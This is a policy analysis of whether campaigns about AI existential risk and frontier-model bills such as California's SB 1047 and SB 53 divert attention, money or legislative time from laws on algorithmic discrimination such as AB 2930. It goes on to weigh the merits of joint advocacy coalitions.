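*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that anyone who says talk of extinction distracts people by feeding investment in AI must show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the rise kept people from dealing with present harms. The paper suggests that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. It accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people if it were very abstract, dealt only with future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Frontier bills fit part of that description,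 since SB 1047 covered only models that nobody had yet built. But when Scott Wiener promoted SB 53, he named discrimination first among the risks that other bills addressed, rather than playing it down.

### Public concern

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risk. The worry is that if people can only be anxious about so much, someone frightened by talk of extinction may come to see a biased loan decision as minor and stop pressing politicians to address it.

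In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

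One group in each experiment read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a few lines of text underneath. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that people were confusing how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

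| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of: | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

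"Significant" here means that the result passed the usual statistical test after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. The third experiment also measured capability on a ten-point scale. The increases were 0.31 for existential harm and 0.14 for immediate harm, and neither was significant.

Only one of the figures in the last three rows is negative, and all of them should be if talk of extinction made people care less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, though it had no British participants and so did not repeat the second exactly. Whatever they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was both more capable of causing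 immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

Some readers took more from this than it can support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true" and argued that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The first experiment suggests this, because the existential headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, but the effect was weaker in the third. Hoes said more cautiously, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

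No other team seems to have published a replication. The main criticism is about how far the finding extends. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

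A survey respondent can rate two risks eight out of ten without giving up anything, but a legislator has limited staff time and can ask colleagues for only so many favours, so she may have to drop one bill to pass another even if she cares equally about both. She also hears from lobbyists, who were not part of the experiments. Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, while a legislator in Sacramento in 2024 heard about SB 1047 for seven months.

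### Press coverage

According to Nielsen's summary in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that journalists who lead with the possibility of extinction in effect divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the environmental harm of AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies journalism at Northwestern University, on the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI".

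Diakopoulos later helped to count the stories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used a language model to pick out the harms each one reported. Their American sample had 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. An article could fall into several categories:

| Category of risk | Share of American articles |
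|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

Discrimination and system safety thus received almost equal coverage, but neither category matches what the two groups of advocates care about. System safety includes easily broken chatbot guardrails as well as the end of humanity, so stories about loss of control must make up less than a fifth of the total. Some stories about catastrophe fall under malicious use instead, although Allaham and colleagues found very few stories in left-leaning outlets about terrorists getting advice on biological weapons.

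The discrimination category is also too broad, since it includes toxic content. It covers 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. Many of the right-leaning outlets' complaints were about AI models favouring the left, or about Google's Gemini showing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman arrested because of a mistaken facial match. The sample also leaves out paywalled articles. Even so, these figures give little evidence that the press is so focused on extinction that it neglects present harms.

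Other studies had similar results. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to infer the lesson of news stories from twelve outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The words that most distinguished the North American lessons included "exploitation" and "bias" as well as "risk". Much of this negativity had little to do with AI, since the North American outlets were even more negative in their stories on other subjects.

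The total amount of AI coverage can also grow. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that language about danger took up a larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But total coverage grew so much that almost any AI-related subject got more space than before. Critics can fairly point to the larger share, but it need not mean fewer stories about other subjects.

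Companies may draw more news coverage away from present harms than catastrophic risks do. Nielsen cites a 2018 study of British news, which found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. The study predates today's chatbots, but he thinks journalists still tend to follow the industry's lead and take its claims at face value.

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports data from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI incidents. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, the year California passed SB 53, while reports of scams, disinformation and people harmed by their conversations with chatbots rose. Those are also present harms, so if another topic displaced discrimination in the news, it was probably deepfakes rather than catastrophic risk. However, the researchers classified the incidents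 with an AI tool they had not fully validated, and a fall in reports may not mean a fall in discrimination. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also found that some themes gained share while others lost it.

None of these studies measures coverage of bills, and the critics have a better case on coverage. The day after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ayrapetyan (2024) wrote in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* that the bill had held the national spotlight while other important AI bills went largely unnoticed. The neglected bills in the article dealt with training data, state agencies' use of generative AI, and election deepfakes. Ayrapetyan had testified for AB 2930 and worked for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported SB 53 a year later.

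That description of the coverage seems right, but the lack of attention did the bills no obvious harm. The legislature passed all four, and Newsom had already signed three. KQED called some of that year's less publicised bills "sleeper hits". Publicity attracts opponents as well as supporters, and the most famous AI bill of 2024 was among those that failed.

### Did SB 1047 crowd out AB 2930?

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, complained in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The following year offered a test of that claim, when California's legislature considered both SB 1047, on catastrophic harms, and AB 2930, on algorithmic discrimination. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both bills, and only SB 1047 reached the governor. Legislators who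 did not want to seem hostile to the state's most important industry might have decided to pass one big AI bill and drop the other.

| 2024 | AB 2930 (discrimination) | SB 1047 (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|
| April | Assembly privacy committee hears it on the 16th | Senate Judiciary Committee hears it on the 2nd |
| June and July | Senate Judiciary Committee hears it on July 2 | Assembly privacy committee approves it on June 18, and Assembly judiciary committee on July 2 |
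| August 15 | Senate Appropriations Committee cuts it to employment | Assembly Appropriations Committee decides on it |
| August 28 | Senate amends it again | Assembly passes it |
| August 29 | Ready for a final Senate vote | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes |
| August 31 | Senate shelves it | |

The dates give little sign that frontier bills delayed bills on present harms. Each bill got its hearings, and the bills rarely needed the same committee in the same month. The likeliest bottleneck was the Assembly privacy committee, because Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired it while trying to pass AB 2930. Her staff did a great deal of work on SB 1047 in June, but by then AB 2930 had left the committee and was in the Senate.

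The decisive cut to AB 2930, the discrimination bill, came on August 15, when each house's appropriations committee decided all the bills in its "suspense file" at once, as it does twice a year. AB 2930 had passed the Assembly and was before the Senate committee. SB 1047 had passed the Senate, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense Calendar* (2024) shows that it was before that committee. The senators who cut AB 2930 were therefore not choosing between the two bills.

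The two committees considered 830 bills that day, according to Cal Cities' *Here are the bills that survived the suspense file carnage* (2024), so SB 1047 was a tiny part of their load. RCRC's *Legislative Appropriations Committees Address Bills and Send Over 500 Measures Forward* (2024), a bulletin from an association of rural counties, reports that the Assembly committee stopped about 32% of the bills before it, compared with the usual 25%. The Senate committee stopped about 34%, also well above its normal rate. Senators voted 4 to 2 to let AB 2930 continue, but only after narrowing it.

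Business complaints explain their cuts to the bill better than a shortage of time does. A committee that only lacked time could have held the bill, as it held a third of the others. Until that day, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill had covered ten fields, including jobs, housing, utilities, legal services and voting. Each field brought its own opponents. KQED names the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the drug companies Pfizer and Genentech, and the dating app Bumble among nearly 100 companies that opposed it. SB 1047 would have required nothing of most such companies, since few of them were likely to spend $100 million training a model.

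California's privacy agency warned in July that AB 2930 had "significant overlap" with the state's privacy law (CPPA, 2024), a complaint that SB 1047 did not face. The agency and the Civil Rights Department were already drafting rules expected to curb discrimination by hiring software. After senators narrowed the bill to employment, much of what remained would have overlapped with those rules, which helps explain why Bauer-Kahan gave it up.

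The Senate found time for AB 2930 in the same week that it gave SB 1047 final approval. Plural Policy, which tracks legislation, shows that senators voted 31 to 9 to suspend a procedural rule and then amended the bill. Three days after the vote, Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file about fifteen minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). KQED reports that Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill because of the August 15 cut. She promised a stronger one the next year, and her reported remarks do not blame SB 1047.

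Bills like AB 2930 have also failed when no frontier bill was competing for attention. Bauer-Kahan's first version died in an appropriations committee in 2023, before Wiener had introduced SB 1047, so competition from a frontier bill cannot explain its failure. Her third, AB 1018, stalled in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the industry's concerns helped to stop it, but SB 53 was moving through the legislature that month and may also have drawn attention away from it. The governors who blocked or weakened similar laws in Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut usually cited the burden on business, and none is known to have said that a frontier bill should go first.

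Ayrapetyan thought SB 1047 had become the center of attention, but gave a different reason for California's failure to regulate automated decisions. Such decisions are made in so many sectors that a law is hard to design, and legislators lack the expertise to judge them all. The article's best example is AB 2013, the bill on training data, which at first covered automated decisions as well as generative AI. After legislators removed automated decisions, it passed both houses with no votes against. It did so in the same session as SB 1047, which suggests that the problem was breadth rather than the attention SB 1047 received.

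If frontier bills crowded out bills on present harms, the effect should appear in the states that passed them, but legislatures in Illinois and California passed both kinds. Illinois enacted SB 315, a frontier law, and SB 3777, a civil-rights law on employers' methods, within four weeks of each other. California's legislature passed both SB 53, a frontier bill, and the first No Robo Bosses bill in September 2025, though Newsom signed only SB 53. A count of laws across states might seem to support the critics, since three states had enacted frontier laws by the end of 2026, while Colorado had repealed the strongest parts of its discrimination law.

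SB 1047 may still have had a smaller effect on AB 2930. A senator who had decided to defy the technology industry on one bill may have been less willing to defy it on another, and would have had no reason to say so in public. SB 1047 could also have helped AB 2930 by keeping the industry's lobbyists too busy to put their full effort into opposing it. But AB 2930 had enough opponents to fail even without SB 1047.

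### Money and staff

Critics also argue that donors and talented staff who might have focused on discrimination have gone to AI safety instead. The size of the AI safety movement's funding makes this plausible. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* says that the movement has "hundreds of millions of dollars behind it" and names the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn among its backers. The article is a polemic against SB 1047 and doesn't show how much of the money paid for lobbying and how much for research.

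Work on present harms has large donors too. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give it more than $200 million, without saying over how many years. The two totals may be similar, but neither is a budget for state campaigns. The most relevant comparison here would be between what the two groups spent on bills such as SB 53 and AB 1018, but nobody seems to have published one.

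Individual grants are easier to follow. The Ford Foundation has supported two of the best-known organisations working on present harms:

| Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |

Ford gave both organisations more per year after the spring of 2023, when the open letters made extinction a public issue, than it had before. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the letters appeared. One can also infer little from two recipients and one donor about smaller groups, or about what happened after 2023. But the figures are the opposite of what one would expect if concern about extinction had quickly drawn money away.

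No published source shows a donor moving money from civil-rights technology work to AI safety. The two causes also have mostly different donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn made their fortunes in technology, while Ford and MacArthur, the other large funder of these organisations, are old foundations that support many kinds of social-justice work. If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, he might have given the money to something unrelated to AI. It would be harder to detect a new donor who became interested in AI, considered both causes and chose safety, because that choice would not show in either group's accounts.

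Encode is the closest thing to an example of staff being diverted from present harms. It began by fighting risk scores for defendants, but by 2024 it was sponsoring SB 1047 and had not registered support for AB 2930. Some effort that began in algorithmic justice therefore moved to frontier bills. Whether this hurt civil-rights advocates depends on what Encode would otherwise have done. It grew as its concerns widened, and without that it might have stayed too small to help much in Sacramento. Economic Security California Action, which also sponsored SB 1047, negotiated details of AB 2930 the same spring, so sponsoring a frontier bill did not prevent serious work on discrimination.

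### Did discrimination bills use up goodwill?

Bills on present harms may also make frontier bills harder to pass. Bills on automated decisions bind schools, landlords and small employers, and may make legislators and governors dislike AI regulation in general. Writers worried about catastrophe have complained about the cost of such laws, as Zvi Mowshowitz did in opposing the Texas bill, but nobody seems to have documented a frontier bill that failed for this reason.

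The state record offers little support for the idea that frontier bills draw attention away from present harms. Newsom never had to decide on AB 2930. In his message vetoing SB 1047, he criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions, which was the subject of AB 2930, and did not complain of too many AI laws. A year later, the industry strongly opposed AB 1018 until the eve of adjournment, and SB 53 still became law that month. AB 1018 may even have helped SB 53 by making its disclosure requirements for a few rich developers look modest. In Illinois, the House passed both the 2024 law on hiring software and, two years later, SB 315 without a vote against either.

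The reverse claim, that laws on present harms put frontier laws at risk, is more persuasive in Washington, where President Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 law in his order against state AI laws. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked both kinds of law, so hostility to Colorado's law could have caused AI safety advocates to lose frontier laws too. By June 2026, though, the draft of the Great American AI Act directly targeted frontier laws.

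## Do joint campaigns strengthen both groups?

If frontier bills do little to crowd out bills on present harms, the two groups have less reason to avoid each other and might achieve more together. They have often worked together to defend state laws against Congress, which has so far not overridden those laws. They have seldom campaigned together for a new law, so there are few results to judge. Political scientists have found that coalitions of diverse groups tend to do better than coalitions of similar ones, but most of their evidence comes from Congress and federal agencies.

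### What each group could gain

An alliance could give each group access to legislators it has trouble reaching. SB 1047's early supporters were mostly research organisations, startups and investors. Few of these have many members in a typical legislator's district, while unions and disability groups often do. AI safety groups could offer technical knowledge in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation plans to begin its fifty-state programme by identifying emerging bills and offering expertise on them. Its president, Brad Carson, said that "the state arena can no longer be treated as a secondary front", according to Route Fifty.

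AI safety advocates also have allies on the right. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration attracted the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as well as the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Civil-rights advocates could benefit from such allies, since a Republican governor vetoed Virginia's bill and a Republican administration challenged Colorado's law in court. But allies who want human control over AI, such as Bannon, may still oppose impact assessments.

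Both groups want to protect whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer at a software company discovers that its hiring tool rejects deaf applicants and that her managers have hidden the test results. SB 53's protections don't cover her, because they apply only to employees whose work involves catastrophic risks. A broader law could protect both her and someone at a frontier developer who found that a model had helped a customer design a weapon.

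Groups that defend whistleblowers have already joined the fight over preemption. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they warned that preemption would threaten insiders at AI companies and the state safeguards those insiders had helped bring about. They cited a June 2024 open letter in which more than a dozen current and former employees of leading AI companies described confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation as barriers to speaking up.

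Incident reports and audits would be harder to combine. One state office could receive reports of both discrimination and safety incidents, even though Colorado's 2024 law and SB 53 set very different reporting deadlines. But a joint bill would need separate standards for each kind of audit, because an auditor who can tell whether a model helps with biological weapons may know nothing about employment statistics.

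The two groups also share an opponent in Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) financed by the AI industry. The PAC says it supports federal regulation and has raised more than $140 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 organisations concerned with children's safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety urged several Democrats in Congress to disavow the PAC's endorsement. They objected to its support for preemption and its ties to the Trump administration (*Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, The Tech Oversight Project, 2026). The organisations could make this joint request without agreeing on what an AI law should contain.

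### What each group could lose

Partners who write a joint list of demands tend to drop whatever one of them finds awkward. When ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September, they left whistleblower protection out of their "minimum threshold" for a federal law and listed it among the measures that also deserved attention, though it is hardly controversial among such groups.

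Bias testing would probably be even harder to keep on a joint list of demands, because both business and the Trump administration object to it. Some of AI safety advocates' demands are also at risk of being dropped. ARI helped to organise the state legislators' letter against the Great American AI Act, but the letter left out loss of control.

Money could also make the partnership unequal. Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three political committees, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is about sixty times the three-year grant that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023. The two organisations do different work, but in a joint campaign the partner that pays for the advertisements will usually have the most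 say over their content and may also get most of the credit.

A quarter of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic, one of the companies that frontier AI laws regulate. A civil-rights group that campaigned with a partner funded this way might find it harder to convince people that it was independent when it asked for developers to be liable for discrimination. No published account describes this happening. The funding imbalance between the two movements may be growing. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that AI safety committees had become "a major funding force" by October.

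Each group could lose supporters because of its allies. Public First Action has one committee for Republican candidates and another for Democrats, and it needs both parties to trust it. Shaunna Thomas, who helps lead Guardrails Alliance, a rival to Leading the Future, told the *New York Times* that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector, as Blavity reported. Republicans who worry about AI are unlikely to join a campaign framed that way. Civil-rights advocates may have members who would object to any campaign that includes Bannon.

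### Studies of lobbying coalitions

The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, using records of which interest groups had publicly supported or opposed each one. He studied whether a committee took each bill up, either by debating and amending it or by sending it to the full chamber. Most bills in Congress never reach that stage.

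Committees favoured bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes, which Lorenz calls "interest diversity" in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Other things being equal, large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones. Lorenz also found that supporters' campaign contributions had a trivial and statistically insignificant association with committee action.

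Lorenz's explanation is that a committee chair has little time and does not want to waste it on a bill that will fail later. If nurses, farmers and bankers all support a bill, the chair can infer that many legislators will have a reason to vote for it. This information is more useful when different parties control different parts of government, because a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. Diverse coalitions did have more influence in years of divided control.

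On this reasoning, an AI safety group's support would help a civil-rights bill more than another civil-rights group's would. AB 2930's supporters were nearly all civil-rights, legal, labour or consumer groups, while its opponents came from many industries, so the opposition probably had more interest diversity. A letter from Encode would have added a new kind of supporter but narrowed that gap only slightly.

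Lorenz's findings apply only partly to state AI bills. A chair in Congress can kill a bill by ignoring it, but Colorado's constitution requires committees to consider every bill, and California's main AI bills all got hearings. Those bills met resistance later, from appropriations committees and the governor, and Lorenz did not study vetoes. Divided government was also rare, with Democrats holding the governorship and both chambers in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York throughout the period. Groups may also prefer to support bills that already look likely to advance, which would make their coalitions seem more effective than they are.

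Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied a different stage, when a federal agency has proposed a rule and asks the public to comment. She analysed organisations' jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that mixed different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Coalitions had more influence if they were larger and better funded, and if the rule attracted little public attention.

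Dwidar and Lorenz reached opposite results on size and money. One possible reason is that Lorenz measured campaign contributions, which agencies do not receive. A detailed comment is more likely to sway an agency, and writing one requires paid staff.

Dwidar's study may be the more useful guide to what happens after a state passes an AI law. In April 2026 Illinois still had no rules for carrying out its 2024 law on hiring software, and few people outside the field were following the issue. If state agencies behave like federal ones, a joint comment from a disability group, a union and an AI safety group would come close to the conditions in which Dwidar found coalitions most influential. But her result on bipartisan coalitions is a reason to doubt that signatures from both left and right would sway an agency.

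There is less research on state legislatures. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) noted that few studies connect lobbying with a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures systematically record groups' positions. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which do.

The closest evidence comes from climate bills in California. Researchers found that letters of support from smaller, less politically active groups made a bill more likely to pass committee, particularly when the letters came from different kinds of organisation. This is encouraging for the many civil-rights and AI safety groups that only send a letter. Like bills on automated decisions, climate bills affect many industries at once, but legislators have had decades to get used to climate bills.

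None of this research compares AI bills. *CHORUS*, a public dataset of interest groups' positions on bills in 17 states, sorts groups into coalitions by those positions. Someone could use the same method to check whether AI bills with mixed support do better.

### For and against a lasting alliance

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that people worried about near-term problems and people worried about long-term ones look for policies that both could accept. Independent audits are a good candidate. TechEquity could support them out of concern for rejected tenants and Encode out of concern about biological weapons, without either having to persuade the other to share its concern.

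AI safety advocates might also learn from their partners. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who described too much of the AI safety community as a "giant homogenous blob of correlated views" whose members read the same things, have the same friends and so make the same mistakes. Civil-rights advocates have spent years watching employers get round the law. In 2024 they saw that a vendor could escape AB 2930 by adding a disclaimer to its marketing, and they got the wording changed. AI safety advocates could benefit from similar help with their own definitions.

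Krier was not recommending such an alliance, and he was disappointed that parts of the AI policy world had become "so comfortable with populism" and willing to sacrifice principles to get their way. He works for a company that must comply with frontier AI laws, but some AI safety advocates have a similar worry. Someone who, like Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks laws on hiring software cost too much would have to support policy they consider bad to gain allies for policy they consider good.

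Some people on the civil-rights side distrust talk of catastrophic risk. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. They suggested that the real reason for a slowdown in AI could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money, rather than safety. A reader who accepts this will not want a civil-rights group to endorse the companies' account of themselves. But a frontier law could be useful whatever the companies' motives, and before SB 53 no state required developers to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities.

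The two groups may also have a practical reason to work separately. The September 2026 collection by Akinwumi and colleagues has essays on hiring, disability, the siting of data centres, immigration surveillance, Latino civil rights, state law and voting, but none devoted to catastrophic risk. An organisation covering that many subjects would have to neglect one of them to work seriously on frontier models. It could still endorse a bill on frontier models with little effort, as TechEquity did with SB 53, without entering a permanent alliance.

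### The election demands of 2026

A broad alliance faced its first test in the midterm elections. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, launched in June under the progressive organisers Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix. A website in its name describes a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and experienced campaigners on corporate power and civil rights.

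In an October 7 letter, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Safety regulations could cover chatbots that harm children, models that help make weapons, or software that rejects disabled applicants.

Guardrails Alliance's web page *Who we are* gives a better idea of the campaign's priorities. Its main subjects are control of AI by a few companies, money in politics, jobs, children and data centres. It cites polls in which 69% of voters said a small group of technology companies should not be left to develop AI, and eight in ten parents wanted more guardrails for their children. Both civil-rights and AI safety advocates belong to the campaign, but the page omits each group's most distinctive concern. It mentions civil rights when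 describing the members, but not discrimination in hiring, housing or credit, and it calls for "meaningful AI safety rules" without mentioning biological weapons or loss of control.

Guardrails Action has partners that work on discrimination. It joined Disability Rights California, Equal Rights Advocates, the Communications Workers of America and the Consumer Federation of America in signing a 2026 letter to Senate leaders against preemption, which Check My Ads published. Gold's headline describes the groups behind the October demands as progressive, so this alliance appears to cover a wider range of issues than of political views.

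Curi reported that the super PAC backed up the warning with $1.2 million of advertising against three congressional candidates Leading the Future had supported. That was less than 1% of what Leading the Future had raised. Two of the candidates were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, one of the Democrats the Tech Oversight Project's coalition had asked in April to disavow the industry's endorsement. Opposing a sitting Democrat shows the threat was serious, but it could be awkward for civil-rights advocates who need his vote on housing or immigration.

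Another pledge for candidates, the AI Pact, included a demand that consumers and companies be able to sue over harms that models cause. In both Sacramento and Denver, civil-rights advocates had asked for a right to sue and failed to get it. The pact's organisers consulted AI safety groups but took their funding from a progressive political committee. All of its early signers were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent from Nebraska, although the organisers said they would welcome Republicans.

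### Defending laws and passing new ones

It is easier for an alliance to stop a bill than to pass one. Lorenz, advising lobbyists on a divided Congress in LegBranch, noted that existing law is easier to defend when all legislation is harder to pass. The organisations that wrote to Congress against preemption had to agree only that states should keep their powers. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, though many others also opposed it.

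Opposition to preemption was still strong in October 2026. Hashim and Irwin reported that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because of preemption, and Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs gave the same reason for disliking the bill. Adam Thierer, a critic of state AI regulation, argued that there would be no national framework unless Congress overrode state laws on frontier models. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the bill that month.

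Joint work for new laws is rarer, but one example is a letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute. The Leadership Conference, Encode and the Future of Life Institute were among the organisations that signed it to ask for new protections for workers. The signatories wrote that employers' use of AI could expose workers to discrimination, violate their privacy and threaten their livelihoods, and that automated systems had already been harming workers for years. Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which had both supported SB 1047, thus endorsed an argument that civil-rights advocates have long made about the workplace. However, signing a letter to Congress is a smaller commitment than working on a bill in Sacramento.

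In the states, most of the help has gone from unions and civil-rights advocates to AI safety advocates. SB 53 became law with support from a mix of groups, consistent with Lorenz's findings, but Newsom had other good reasons to sign it. The evidence that working together helps both groups is therefore much better for joint defence than for joint campaigns for new laws.

A fairer test would be for an AI safety group to co-sponsor a bill such as AB 1018 while legislators were still writing it. The group could help draft the audit rules, and it would bring a kind of supporter that AB 2930 lacked. But it would also face opposition from banks, hospitals and insurers that have had little reason to fight frontier bills, and some of them might start fighting those bills too.
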